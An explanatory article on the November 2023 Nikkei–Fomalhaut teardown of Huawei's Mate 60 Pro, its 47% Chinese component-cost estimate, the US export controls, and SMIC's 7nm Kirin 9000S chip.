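# The 2023 Nikkei–Fomalhaut teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and its estimate of Chinese component share

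## US controls on Huawei and the Chinese-made chip in the Mate 60 Pro, 2019 to September 2023

In November 2023 the Japanese news group Nikkei and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo research firm, took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro smartphone and estimated that Chinese parts made up 47% of the cost of its components. The share was 29% in the Mate 40 Pro, Huawei's 2020 flagship. The figure mattered outside the phone industry because the new phone's main chip, the Kirin 9000S, was made in a Chinese factory, using a manufacturing process that US export controls were meant to deny China.

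A teardown identifies each part of a device, its supplier and its likely price. The prices add up to the component cost, or bill of materials, which excludes research, marketing and profit; for the Mate 60 Pro it came to $422. Most of the political argument was about one part, the system-on-chip (SoC), which combines the processor, the graphics and often the modem that connects the phone to the network. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the company's Kirin SoCs but needs a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. Until 2020 it used TSMC in Taiwan.

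Huawei was near the front of the field in late 2018, when only it and Apple sold phones with 7nm processors, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published in autumn 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The label "7nm" (nanometres) refers to a generation of chip manufacturing and no longer matches any length on the chip. Lower numbers mean denser circuits that use less power.

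### The controls and their gaps

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the notice from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cited a US indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, including the unlicensed supply of American goods, technology and banking services to Iran. The notice also listed 68 Huawei affiliates, including HiSilicon, and set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications.

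The requirement covered only items "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), which broadly meant goods of US origin and foreign goods with enough controlled US content. It did not cover many of the chips that American companies made abroad. According to CSIS, Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei advanced chips from foreign plants. HiSilicon used American software to design replacements for other chips, and ordered the replacements from foreign foundries that ran largely on American machines.

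Commerce responded in May 2020 with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2020), required foundries anywhere in the world to get a licence before shipping Huawei any chip designed by Huawei or its listed affiliates, if essential equipment in the plant derived from specified US technology or software. This covered TSMC's work for HiSilicon. The rule did not cover chips that other companies had designed, and chips already in production on 15 May could ship until 14 September. Huawei used the interval to build a large stockpile.

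Commerce closed the second of those openings on 17 August 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applied the licence requirement to any chip from such a plant, "no matter from whose design", if Huawei was a party to the transaction or the chip would go into a Huawei product. Commerce also ended a temporary licence that had let companies support existing Huawei phones and networks. Its one concession was that officials would consider, case by case, foreign-made items that could support only 4G and older networks.

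That left Huawei looking for a foundry in China, where the most advanced was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Commerce added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing evidence of dealings with China's military industry. Its licence policy was much looser for SMIC than for Huawei. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm and below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits with light. Commerce would review applications for all other items case by case. The law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out in *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* that the rule did not specify which items were "uniquely required".

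Very few machines were "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Nearly all the equipment that makes 10nm chips can also make 14nm chips, and industry sources told CSIS that reuse between the two sometimes exceeds 90%. Exporters could therefore truthfully say that a machine did not meet the "uniquely required" test, and Commerce frequently approved the sale. Machines that American firms built in Singapore or Malaysia sometimes needed no licence at all. A Reuters analysis of Commerce documents counted 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, and 113 worth $61 billion for Huawei's. According to CSIS's industry sources, denials became the norm for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. The listing did definitely stop EUV equipment, but the Dutch government mattered more than Washington in this case because the only supplier of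 complete EUV machines is the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch had reportedly agreed informally in early 2020 to withhold the machines.

The rules of 7 October 2022 went beyond named companies to China as a whole. They required a licence for items going to any plant in China that made chips past certain thresholds, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out:

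- logic chips (processors) of 16nm or 14nm and below, with modern non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, a device's working memory, of 18nm half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, its permanent storage, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support production there, which put maintenance and advice at risk as well as new machines. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security called China's ability to make such chips at home contrary to US national security interests. CSIS reads the policy as an attempt to push Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14nm.

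By then SMIC already owned most of what it needed. It had offered 14nm production since 2019 and had bought machines heavily before and after its listing. The broadest of the new equipment restrictions depended on what the exporter knew about where a machine would end up. Foreign suppliers could also replace American ones, because Japan's own controls took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with deliveries under existing Dutch licences allowed until 1 January 2024. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS. It is less clear whether SMIC also broke the rules. One of CSIS's sources described the diversion of American parts and materials as "rampant", while others called the rumours about complete machines entirely false, and nobody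 produced proof.

### Huawei's phones without 5G

The 2020 rules hurt Huawei gradually, as its chip stockpile ran down. TSMC stopped making 5G chips for Huawei in September 2020. SMIC's 14nm process could not fill the gap, because a 5G phone built on 14nm or 28nm chips would be larger, cost more and drain its battery faster, as Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch explain in *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* (CSIS, September 2023).

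HiSilicon's share of the world's smartphone chip supply fell from 16% in the second quarter of 2020 to zero by the third quarter of 2022, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechNode's *Huawei's chip company HiSilicon market share down to 0 in 2022 Q3* (2022). Huawei's main flagships of 2021 and 2022, the P50 and Mate 50 lines, used non-5G Qualcomm chips that it had permission to buy, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei is reportedly all out of its homegrown chips*.

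Huawei's worldwide revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. The company sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. These figures somewhat overstate the fall in demand for its phones, because in the meantime Huawei had sold Honor, which CSIS describes as the majority of its consumer smartphone business. Still, Huawei had once competed with Apple for the newest chips, and it now had no 5G phone chip of its own left to sell.

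### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China. The phone supported 5G. Within days TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, reported that SMIC had manufactured the processor on its second 7nm-class process, N+2.

TechInsights identified the chip's maker and manufacturing process from its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The chip's markings, Hi36A0 GFCV120, were not enough on their own because they were similar to those in Huawei phones of 2020 and 2021, as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes. The die measured 107 mm², against 105 mm² for the older Kirin 9000. TechInsights attributed it to SMIC because of "various identifying features", which its public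 summary does not list. The analysts then measured pitches, the distances from one repeated feature to the next: between transistor gates, between the silicon fins that form the transistors, and between the lowest layers of metal wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than those of 5nm chips, which put the chip at 7nm.

TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 processor, the Kirin 9000, on its 5nm process, so the new processor's manufacturing was a generation behind its predecessor's. TSMC and Samsung were by then producing 3nm chips. It was new, however, for a Chinese foundry to make a complete phone SoC at the 7nm level without EUV, including SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* records it as the first such chip the firm had found in commercial use.

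SMIC had made a 7nm chip before the one in the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights found it in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and described it in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. SMIC had been making that chip since at least July 2021, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Stratfor's *China* (2022). It used the earlier N+1 process and was easier to make, because a mining chip doesn't need the dense SRAM that a phone processor does. In *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, says SMIC was working on 7nm in 2018 and 2019 and announced it in early 2020, and admits that he had not thought it commercially feasible. Work on N+2 was also under way by early 2020, according to CSIS. So much of the development came before the October 2022 rules, and some of it came before the US listed SMIC itself.

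HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S and SMIC made it in Shanghai, so the chip is Chinese by both supplier and place of manufacture. The equipment used to make it was largely foreign. A TechInsights follow-up on the mining chip was headlined *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, but its text refers only to the *most advanced* equipment, a much narrower claim. Industry experts told CSIS that all of China's toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7nm plant, and that no 7nm plant anywhere ran without US technology. The design software was probably American too. Only American firms had mature tools for 7nm design, and they had been barred since 2020 from renewing Huawei's licences, so industry officials thought Huawei had most likely used a pirated copy. Huawei had announced its own design software in March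 2023, but for 14nm.

### Printing 7nm features without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A developer washes away part of the coating, and etching then cuts the exposed pattern into the material underneath. Factories repeat this for each layer of the chip. The finest pattern that a single exposure can print follows a standard formula:

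half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures the range of angles over which the lens gathers it, and k₁ reflects the quality of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35. In one exposure, they can print a half-pitch of about 36 nm at best, or lines that repeat every 72 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7nm-class chip repeats roughly every 40 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print such wiring in one exposure.

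DUV gets there by multi-patterning, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. Engineers divide one dense layer among several masks, each with its lines far enough apart for DUV to print.
2. The machine exposes the first mask, and the factory etches those lines into a temporary layer on the wafer.
3. The wafer gets a fresh coating and goes back into the machine, which prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first.
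4. After the last pass, another etch transfers the combined pattern into the chip.

Schleich and Reinsch, writing for CSIS, estimate that SMIC's process might need three or four passes. Each pass occupies an expensive machine, so a plant with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers and spends more on energy and maintenance. Each pass must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, or lines touch or break and the chip fails. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains, in connection with a later SMIC process, that these placement errors get worse the further a factory pushes multi-patterning.

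7nm production is still possible with DUV, and it need not be wasteful. TSMC reached mass production at 7nm by 2018 without EUV, and its early output in 2017 already had a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) of 76%.

### How many of SMIC's chips worked

Estimates of SMIC's yield in autumn 2023 ranged from as low as 15% to above 50%. Schleich and Reinsch wrote that it could be as low as 15%. In *Huawei's new smartphone uses more China-made parts than previous models*, the Reuters reporter Brenda Goh cited unnamed research firms that put it below 50%, compared with an industry norm of 90% or more, and expected only 2 to 4 million chips as a result. Hutcheson told her that "above 50%" was reasonable because SMIC had made the chip far more cleanly than the earlier 7nm one. Industry sources told CSIS, for its longer paper, that the yield was roughly 50%.

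The spread in yield estimates matters because a foundry pays for the whole wafer however many of its chips work. CSIS assumed, for illustration, $10,000 per wafer and 550 Huawei chips on each. A working chip would then cost about $18 at a perfect yield, $36 at 50% and $121 at 15%, and the last figure would be a large item in a phone with $422 of parts. Yield also affects volume. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC was devoting about a third of a monthly capacity of 35,000 advanced wafers to 7nm, which would produce some 38 million working chips a year at 50% and under 12 million at 15%. Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 alone, so either its plans were unrealistic or the 15% estimate was too pessimistic.

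The second seems more likely, but nobody outside the two companies had measured the yield. Hutcheson was judging from how the finished chip looked, the research firms and industry sources were anonymous, and Schleich and Reinsch gave no source for their 15%. Huawei and SMIC did not respond to Reuters, and the yield of N+2 in 2023 remains unsettled.

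## What the November 2023 teardown found

Nikkei Asia reported the teardown on 13 November 2023, eleven weeks after the phone's launch. Fomalhaut, led by chief executive Minatake Kashio, compared the phone with the similarly priced Mate 40 Pro. Two summaries of the Nikkei article give its main figures. Yuan's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro teardown reveals 47% Chinese parts in phone*, written for the Chinese trade outlet JW Insights, is the fuller of the two. *China's 'Smartphone Independence' Advances*, from South Korea's Asia Business Daily, adds the Chinese and American shares for the Mate 40 Pro.

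### How Fomalhaut arrives at a share

Fomalhaut adds up its cost estimates for the parts by country. Each country's share is a fraction of the estimated total component cost, according to Nikkei Asia's *Huawei boosts ratio of Chinese parts in new smartphones to 60%*. An expensive display therefore counts for far more than a cheap chip, however hard the chip is to make. The Nikkei Asia article is about later phones and also gives a lower Chinese share for 2023.

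Identifying the parts involves some guesswork. *5G Base Station & Smartphone* (Kashio, 2020) describes how Fomalhaut examined other equipment. The firm buys a product on the consumer market, opens it, and labels the chips on each circuit board with a maker and a part number. Some labels are marked "assumption", including the one for the main processor of a Hisense phone, and others read "unknown". Kashio warns that the analysts had limited access to information and that their findings describe the first production lot, so a later phone of the same model may contain different parts. For its cost estimates, Fomalhaut divides a device into more than 100 categories.

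Prices are harder to determine, because outsiders don't see Huawei's contracts. The Kirin 9000S has no obvious market price, since Huawei gets it from its own subsidiary. An inefficient Chinese factory can therefore raise the Chinese component share. If a poor yield made the chip cost $50 more than Fomalhaut assumed, the share would rise from 47% to about 53% without any change in the phone.

### The shares by country

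Asterisks in the table mark figures derived from the reported ones.

| Origin of parts | Mate 40 Pro (2020) | Value | Mate 60 Pro (2023) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | $104* | 47% | $198 |
| South Korea | 31%* | $112* | 36% | $152* |
| Japan | 19% | $68* | 1% | $4* |
| United States | 3% | $11* | 2% | $8* |
| Other or unidentified | 18%* | $65* | 14%* | $59* |
| Total | 100% | about $360* | 100% | $422 |

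The reported figures are consistent. Yuan values the Chinese parts at $198, which is 47% of $422, and says this is roughly 90% more than in the Mate 40 Pro. Dividing $198 by 1.9 gives about $104 for the older phone, which at a 29% share implies a total of about $360. Because the 90% and 29% are rounded, that total could be anywhere from about $345 to $375.

The value of Chinese parts nearly doubled, but the newer phone also contained about $60 more in parts overall. The derived value of parts not attributed to China therefore fell by only one eighth, from about $256 to $224 per phone, even though the Chinese share rose by 18 percentage points.

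The "other or unidentified" row, at 14%, could include parts from Taiwan or Europe as well as parts whose makers Fomalhaut could not name. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* also reports "quite a few" unknown chipmakers in the cheaper Mate 60, and a belief that most, if not all, were Chinese. If all of that 14% were Chinese, the Chinese share for the Mate 60 Pro would be 61%.

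### Which parts changed supplier

Huawei replaced the Mate 40 Pro's organic light-emitting diode (OLED) display, from South Korea's LG Display, with one from BOE Technology Group, a Chinese panel maker. LG Display and Samsung had stopped supplying panels to Huawei in September 2020, according to Asia Business Daily, because the chips that drive the display used American-supported technology. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* describes the BOE panel's technology as very similar to Samsung's Y-OCTA, a design with the touch sensor built onto the panel.

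Kashio's doubt was about quantity. BOE lagged behind LG and Samsung in mass-production capacity, and he questioned how far it could supply Huawei once the company's phone shipments recovered. Huawei may have planned for this. Li, in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro has 18% more Chinese parts*, mentions a report that the Mate 60 series also used panels from Visionox, another Chinese maker. (The "18%" in Li's title should read 18 percentage points.)

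Huawei switched from the American company Synaptics for touch components in the Mate 40 Pro to Chinese suppliers in the Mate 60 Pro. It also switched from Japan's Sony to South Korea's Samsung for the camera's image sensor. The sensor change probably explains much of the fall in Japan's share from 19% to 1%, though neither summary gives the sensor's price.

The move of SoC manufacture from TSMC to SMIC drew most of the attention. Kashio told Nikkei that people had expected China's own technology to be "seven years behind", and that he was surprised to see it catch up in five. Yuan does not say what Kashio was measuring. He was probably thinking of the processor, since the Kirin 9000S came five years after TSMC's mass production at 7nm in 2018. If so, "catch up" is too strong, because TSMC and Samsung had moved on to 3nm by then.

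TechInsights identified further Chinese chips in the phone's radio, where Huawei had once relied on American firms such as Skyworks and Qorvo. A Bloomberg article carried by AJOT, a transport trade journal, in September 2023 named three of the suppliers:

- Beijing OnMicro Electronics supplied a front-end module, which amplifies and filters signals on their way to and from the antenna.
- Guangzhou Runxin Information Technology, whose largest shareholders have state backing, supplied the transceiver, which converts between radio waves and the signals that the modem processes.
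- Hwa Create, a military contractor in Beijing, supplied the modem for satellite calls.

The Mate 60 and Mate 60 Pro+ had a similar mix. HiSilicon supplied 8 of the 27 main chips that TechInsights lists for the Mate 60, including a 5G front-end module and a power amplifier. In the more expensive Pro+, almost all the radio components came from China, mostly from makers the analysts could not identify, according to TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro+ ALN-AL10 Smartphone*.

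These radio chips were a technical advance for Huawei, but they had little effect on a share calculated by cost. The American parts in the Mate 40 Pro cost about $11 in total, so replacing them all with Chinese parts could have added only 3 percentage points to the Chinese share. TechInsights estimated that the Mate 60 Pro's vapour chamber, a flat metal part that spreads heat, cost around $18, more than twice the derived value of all the American parts left in the phone.

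Other descriptions of the phone suggested a Chinese share well above 47%. When Bloomberg wrote about the radio chips, TechInsights had found only one foreign component, SK hynix's memory, but it had not yet examined some parts, including the display. Fomalhaut later attributed 39% of the cost to South Korea, the United States and Japan. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed Chinese media claims that local suppliers accounted for more than 90% of the components. A few expensive foreign parts can make up much of a phone's cost but little of its component count, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the 47%. However, the supplier list behind the claim is a poor basis for any share because it includes distributors, makers of chip factory equipment and companies connected with Huawei's AI model, none of which supply phone parts.

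Hutcheson of TechInsights told Goh that more than half of the phone's silicon, and maybe two-thirds, was domestic, compared with a third in phones from two or three years earlier. He gave this estimate while the examination was still under way and did not say whether it was based on the number of chips or their value.

### How much of the rise came from the display

Nikkei attributed the higher Chinese share largely to the change of display, which it called the phone's most expensive component. Neither summary gives Fomalhaut's price for the display, but prices from other phones and another firm allow a rough test. If the Mate 60 Pro had kept a Korean display at the same price, the Chinese share would be ($198 − display price) / $422.

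TechInsights estimated that the BOE display and touchscreen in the Mate 60 Pro+ cost $49.04 together, according to the engineering news site Electronics360. At that price, the Chinese share without the BOE display would be about 35%, so the switch would account for 12 of the 18 points. Fomalhaut later priced the BOE display in the 2025 Pura 80 Pro at just over $64, which would raise the contribution to 15 points. A Visionox display, which TechInsights put at $31.57 in Electronics360's list for the Pura 70 Pro+, would account for only 7. Nikkei's statement holds at both BOE prices, and BOE made the Mate 60 Pro's panel.

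The claim that the display was the most expensive component is less certain. TechInsights ranked the display third in the Mate 60 Pro+, behind the processor at $65.72 and the main camera at $52.11. Fomalhaut seems to give displays higher cost estimates. In 2021, it put the BOE display at nearly 30% of the Mate 40E's $367 cost, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese components double to 60% in new Huawei smartphone*.

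This explanation may not hold, depending on which country Fomalhaut assigned the SoC to. TechInsights put the Kirin 9000S in the plain Mate 60 at $66.83, which would be 16% of the Mate 60 Pro's component cost. If Fomalhaut had counted the older Kirin as Taiwanese because TSMC made it, and the new one as Chinese because SMIC made it, the change would have added about 16 points to the Chinese share. The processor and a $49 display would together have added 28 points, but the share rose by only 18. Other Chinese parts would therefore have had to lose 10 points, even though Huawei was buying more of them.

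Fomalhaut more likely counted both processors as Chinese because HiSilicon supplied both. The table supports this, since Taiwanese parts would fall in its unattributed row, and that row's derived value dropped by only about $6 between the two phones, far less than the price of a processor. Nikkei's 2021 article also seems to treat HiSilicon's chips as Chinese components, though it names TSMC as the maker of the main one. This is not proof, because unidentified radio chips could have offset the removal of a Taiwanese processor from the unattributed row. But if the inference is right, the Chinese share would still have risen from 29% to about 47% if TSMC, rather than SMIC, had made the newer processor at a similar price.

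### Why the Korean share went up

South Korea's share rose 5 percentage points even though it no longer supplied the display. The calculated value of its parts rose from about $112 to $152. If the lost display was worth between $49 and $64, the value of South Korea's other parts must have risen by roughly $90 to $105.

Samsung's image sensor accounts for some of this. Memory could account for some too, though the older phone's memory was already Korean. iFixit's *Huawei Mate 40 Pro Teardown* found 256 GB of Samsung flash storage and Samsung working memory. The Mate 60 Pro contained SK hynix memory, with 512 GB of flash in at least one phone that analysts opened, so Huawei may simply have been buying more Korean memory.

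The parts named in the summaries don't obviously add up to $152. TechInsights estimated that the 16 GB of SK hynix DRAM in the Mate 60 Pro+ cost $27 and the terabyte of Chinese-made flash in the Pura 70 Pro+ cost $78. Together that is $105, for more memory than the Mate 60 Pro is likely to have held. Unless Fomalhaut priced the memory higher, the other $47 would have to be image sensors and Korean parts that neither summary mentions.

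The phone contained memory from SK hynix, which was not supposed to be supplying Huawei. In September 2023 the company said it no longer did business with Huawei, had opened an investigation and had reported the matter to the US Commerce Department, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix opens probe into use of its chips* (2023). It had stopped supplying Huawei in autumn 2020, when Huawei accounted for about 10% of its sales.

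Asia Business Daily's *'SK Bandochae' in Huawei's New Phone* gives two explanations from industry insiders. Huawei might have stockpiled the chips before the 2020 restrictions took full effect, or it might have bought them later from distributors in China, where general-purpose memory is often resold. Huawei could have stockpiled the DRAM, since SK hynix was already making this type, LPDDR5, in 2020. However, TechInsights' *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023) reports that the earliest phone in which the company had found this particular DRAM chip was a Lenovo model from 2021. Two other Huawei phones from 2023, the Mate X3 and the P60 Pro, also contained it.

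The flash cannot have come from a stockpile built before the restrictions. TechInsights identified it as SK hynix's 176-layer type. SK hynix (2020) announced that generation on 7 December 2020, months after it had cut Huawei off, and the first mobile products were due in the middle of 2021. If SK hynix's denial is true, Huawei must have got the flash through someone else. The teardowns do not show who that was or whether the sale broke US rules.

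A Samsung spokesperson said the company followed US export regulations and denied that it had business ties with Huawei that violated them, according to Daum's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei*. The spokesperson was responding to a report about memory chips, before Nikkei identified the Samsung image sensor in the Mate 60 Pro. Neither summary of the teardown explains how Huawei obtained the sensor.

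## How the 47% compares with other Huawei teardowns, 2019 to 2026

Nikkei and Fomalhaut had been taking Huawei phones apart since 2019, and had already found a higher Chinese share than the Mate 60 Pro's 47%. The Mate 40E, released in March 2021 with a processor made in Taiwan, had a Chinese share of 56.6%. Huawei's 2024 and 2025 flagships were both at 57%.

| Phone | Released | Chinese share | US share | Component cost |
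|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 20 Pro | 2018 | about 25% | about 11% | not given |
| P30 Pro | 2019 | 38.1% | 16.3% | $364 |
| Mate 30, as reported in 2020 | 2019 | 42% | 1% | not given |
| Mate 30, as reported in 2021 | 2019 | 30.0% | 2.6% | about $367 |
| Mate 40 Pro | 2020 | 29% | 3% | about $360 (derived) |
| Mate 40E | 2021 | 56.6% | 5.2% | $367 |
| Mate 60 Pro | 2023 | 47% | 2% | $422 |
| Mate 70 Pro | 2024 | 57% | not given | not given |
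| Pura 80 Pro | 2025 | 57% | not given | $380 |

The Chinese share does not rise steadily, and much of the variation tracks whether the display came from a Chinese supplier. The P30 Pro, Mate 40E, Mate 60 Pro and Pura 80 Pro all had displays from China's BOE. The Mate 40 Pro had one from LG, and the Mate 30 had one from Samsung, according to the 2021 report. The Mate 30 fits this pattern worst, with a Chinese share of 42% despite its Samsung display.

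### Counting parts and adding up prices

American companies supplied only 15 of the P30 Pro's 1,631 parts (0.9%), but those parts cost $59.36, or 16.3% of the total, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI P30 Pro teardown reveals how many parts are from the U.S* (2019). Micron's working memory alone accounted for $40.96 of that. If Huawei had bought the same memory from Samsung at the same price, the American share of the cost would have been about 5%.

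Japanese companies supplied 869 parts, more than half the phone's total, but these made up only 23% of its cost, according to Gizchina's *Huawei P30 Pro build material cost $364*. They averaged about 10 cents each, so most must have been tiny components such as capacitors. Chinese companies supplied 80 parts, 5% of the total, but had the largest share of the cost. The BOE display alone cost $84, or 23% of the cost of the phone.

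The American share fell sharply in the next flagship, the Mate 30. Nikkei's 2020 article on the phone, republished by KrASIA, reports that HiSilicon's radio chips had replaced those of Skyworks. But one flagship's parts are weak evidence of a whole company's purchases. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei spent 70% more with US suppliers in 2019 than in 2018. The American share then rose from 2.6% in the Mate 30 to 5.2% in the Mate 40E, according to Nikkei Asia's 2021 article. The number of kinds of American semiconductor rose from two to six. Kashio thought Huawei might be using chips it had bought before the sanctions.

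### Why the Mate 40E scored above the Mate 60 Pro

The Mate 40E's display was worth about $106, nearly 30% of the phone's component cost. The Mate 60 Pro's display, estimated earlier at $49 to $64, accounts for 12% to 15% of that phone's cost. This difference is large enough to give the older phone a higher Chinese component share.

Excluding the display from both phones removes the gap. Chinese suppliers then account for about 39% of the remaining cost in the Mate 40E and between 37% and 40% in the Mate 60 Pro. The calculation is rough because it uses display prices from other models for the Mate 60 Pro. Still, it gives no sign that the rest of the Mate 60 Pro had a larger Chinese share than the rest of the Mate 40E, even though SMIC had replaced TSMC as the maker of the processor.

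This supports the earlier inference that Fomalhaut counts HiSilicon's processors as Chinese whichever foundry makes them. So does the value of the other Chinese parts, which came to about $101 in the Mate 40E, compared with about $55 in the P30 Pro. The named ones include an antenna switch, a power control chip, a fingerprint sensor and a battery, and $101 would be a lot for parts like these if the total didn't include a processor.

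If a phone's display is Chinese, a fall in the display's price also lowers the phone's Chinese share. If the Pura 80 Pro's display had cost $106 instead of $64, the phone's Chinese share would have been 61%. BOE's progress in making cheaper panels therefore reduces the measured share, even though it is good for Chinese industry.

### Two sets of figures for 2020 and 2023

Nikkei's article on the Mate 70 Pro and Pura 80 Pro compares them with earlier Huawei phones that it describes as "similarly priced" but does not name. It gives a Chinese share of 19% for 2020 and 32% for 2023, whereas the November 2023 teardown found 29% and 47% in phones released in those years.

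Whether Huawei's move to Chinese parts slowed down or sped up after 2023 depends on which set of figures is used. In the set that puts the Chinese share at 47% in 2023, the share rose by 18 points in the three years before and by 10 points afterwards, so the move slowed down. In the set that puts it at 32%, the share rose by 13 points and then by 25, so the move sped up.

The later article's figure for 2023 most likely comes from a different phone. Huawei's P60 Pro came out that spring with a processor from the American company Qualcomm. If the Mate 60 Pro had carried an American processor at the $67 that TechInsights estimated for the Kirin 9000S, its Chinese share would have been 31%. The later article also says Huawei had "switched to" a BOE display, which the Mate 60 Pro already had. This suggests the comparison phone may have had a foreign display. With a foreign display at $64 as the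 only change, the Mate 60 Pro's Chinese share would have been 32%. A comparison phone that differed in just one of these parts could therefore produce the later figure.

The other countries' shares are also easier to explain if the comparison phone was not the Mate 60 Pro. The later article says that Japan, the United States and South Korea together lost more than 20 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Their combined share of the Mate 60 Pro was 39%. If that was the comparison phone, their share must have fallen below 19% in the Mate 70 Pro while China gained only 10 points. The "other or unidentified" share would then have had to grow from 14% to more than 24%, which is odd when Huawei was buying more at home. A Chinese gain of 25 points would account for the three countries' loss without any such growth. The 32% is therefore also unlikely to be a simple misprint.

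Fomalhaut might instead have changed how it assigns parts to countries. If it began assigning processors by place of manufacture, the Kirin in a 2020 phone would move from China to Taiwan. The gap between 29% and 19% is about $36 in the Mate 40 Pro, which is a plausible price for the processor, since Fomalhaut had valued the P30 Pro's Kirin 980 at $30. But this rule would not lower the Mate 60 Pro's score, because SMIC made that phone's processor in China. Treating parts with no identifiable maker more strictly could lower the score, but the gap for the Mate 60 Pro is about $63, and its unidentified radio chips were probably worth far less than that.

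Updated prices could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. If the foreign parts stayed at $224, the Mate 60 Pro's Chinese parts would have to fall from $198 to about $105 to bring the share down to 32%.

The two figures for the Mate 30 are also hard to reconcile. The 12-point gap between 42% and 30.0% is worth about $44, which again could come from counting the processor as Taiwanese instead of Chinese. That would contradict the reading of the Mate 40E above. It would also mean that Fomalhaut changed its rule in 2021, changed it back by 2023 and then changed it again, if the inference about the November 2023 teardown is right. The two articles may instead describe different phones, because Huawei sold the Mate 30 in 4G and 5G versions. The 2020 article specifies a 5G model, while the 2021 one gives the September 2019 launch date, when the 4G version came out. Price changes from year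 to year could also contribute, because Fomalhaut pegged its estimates to market rates.

None of these explanations has been confirmed. Until Nikkei or Fomalhaut names the comparison phones, it is safest to compare figures only within one article. The share rose 18 points between 2020 and 2023 according to the first article, and 25 points between 2023 and 2024 according to the second. Comparing the 29% with the 57%, or the 32% with the 47%, mixes phones or methods that may not match.

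### Silicon, part counts and value added

Hutcheson estimated that more than half of the Mate 60 Pro's silicon, and maybe two-thirds, was domestic. That estimate leaves out the display panel, the battery and the case, so it and Fomalhaut's 47% could both be correct. Hutcheson's figure is closer to what the export controls were about, but far less precise.

TechInsights also counted 33 Chinese parts among 69 in the Pura 70, Huawei's 2024 flagship. The resulting 48% is close to the Mate 60 Pro's 47% only by coincidence. It is a share of the number of parts, and it covers only a selection of them, since a complete phone has well over a thousand.

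Economists who study value added, such as Yuqing Xing, trace the foreign content inside a part instead of crediting its whole price to the supplier's country. HiSilicon designed the Kirin 980 in the P30 Pro, for example, but TSMC made it. If half of the chip's $30 price went to TSMC, and Fomalhaut had counted the whole chip as Chinese, removing TSMC's half would lower the phone's Chinese share from 38.1% to 34%. Any foreign glass, chemicals and driver chips in the $84 BOE display would also have to be subtracted, which could lower the share more than the chip does. The correction can also raise the Chinese share, because Samsung and SK hynix both make some of their memory in China, and wages paid there are Chinese value added.

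Even this measure would not show Huawei's dependence on foreign machines. In national accounting, value added is the value of a product minus the materials and services used up in making it. A lithography machine is a capital investment, not one of those inputs, so a chip that SMIC makes on a Dutch machine still counts mostly as Chinese value added. A phone could therefore approach 100% on any of these measures even if its chips were made in plants full of imported equipment.

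### The false 90% claim about the Pura 70

After the Pura 70 went on sale in April 2024, several Chinese online outlets reported that Fomalhaut had taken it apart and found that more than 90% of its parts came from domestic suppliers. Kashio told the South China Morning Post that he had never commented to anyone about the Pura 70, "because we have not received the product". The newspaper traced the story to a widely circulated post on Chinese social media.

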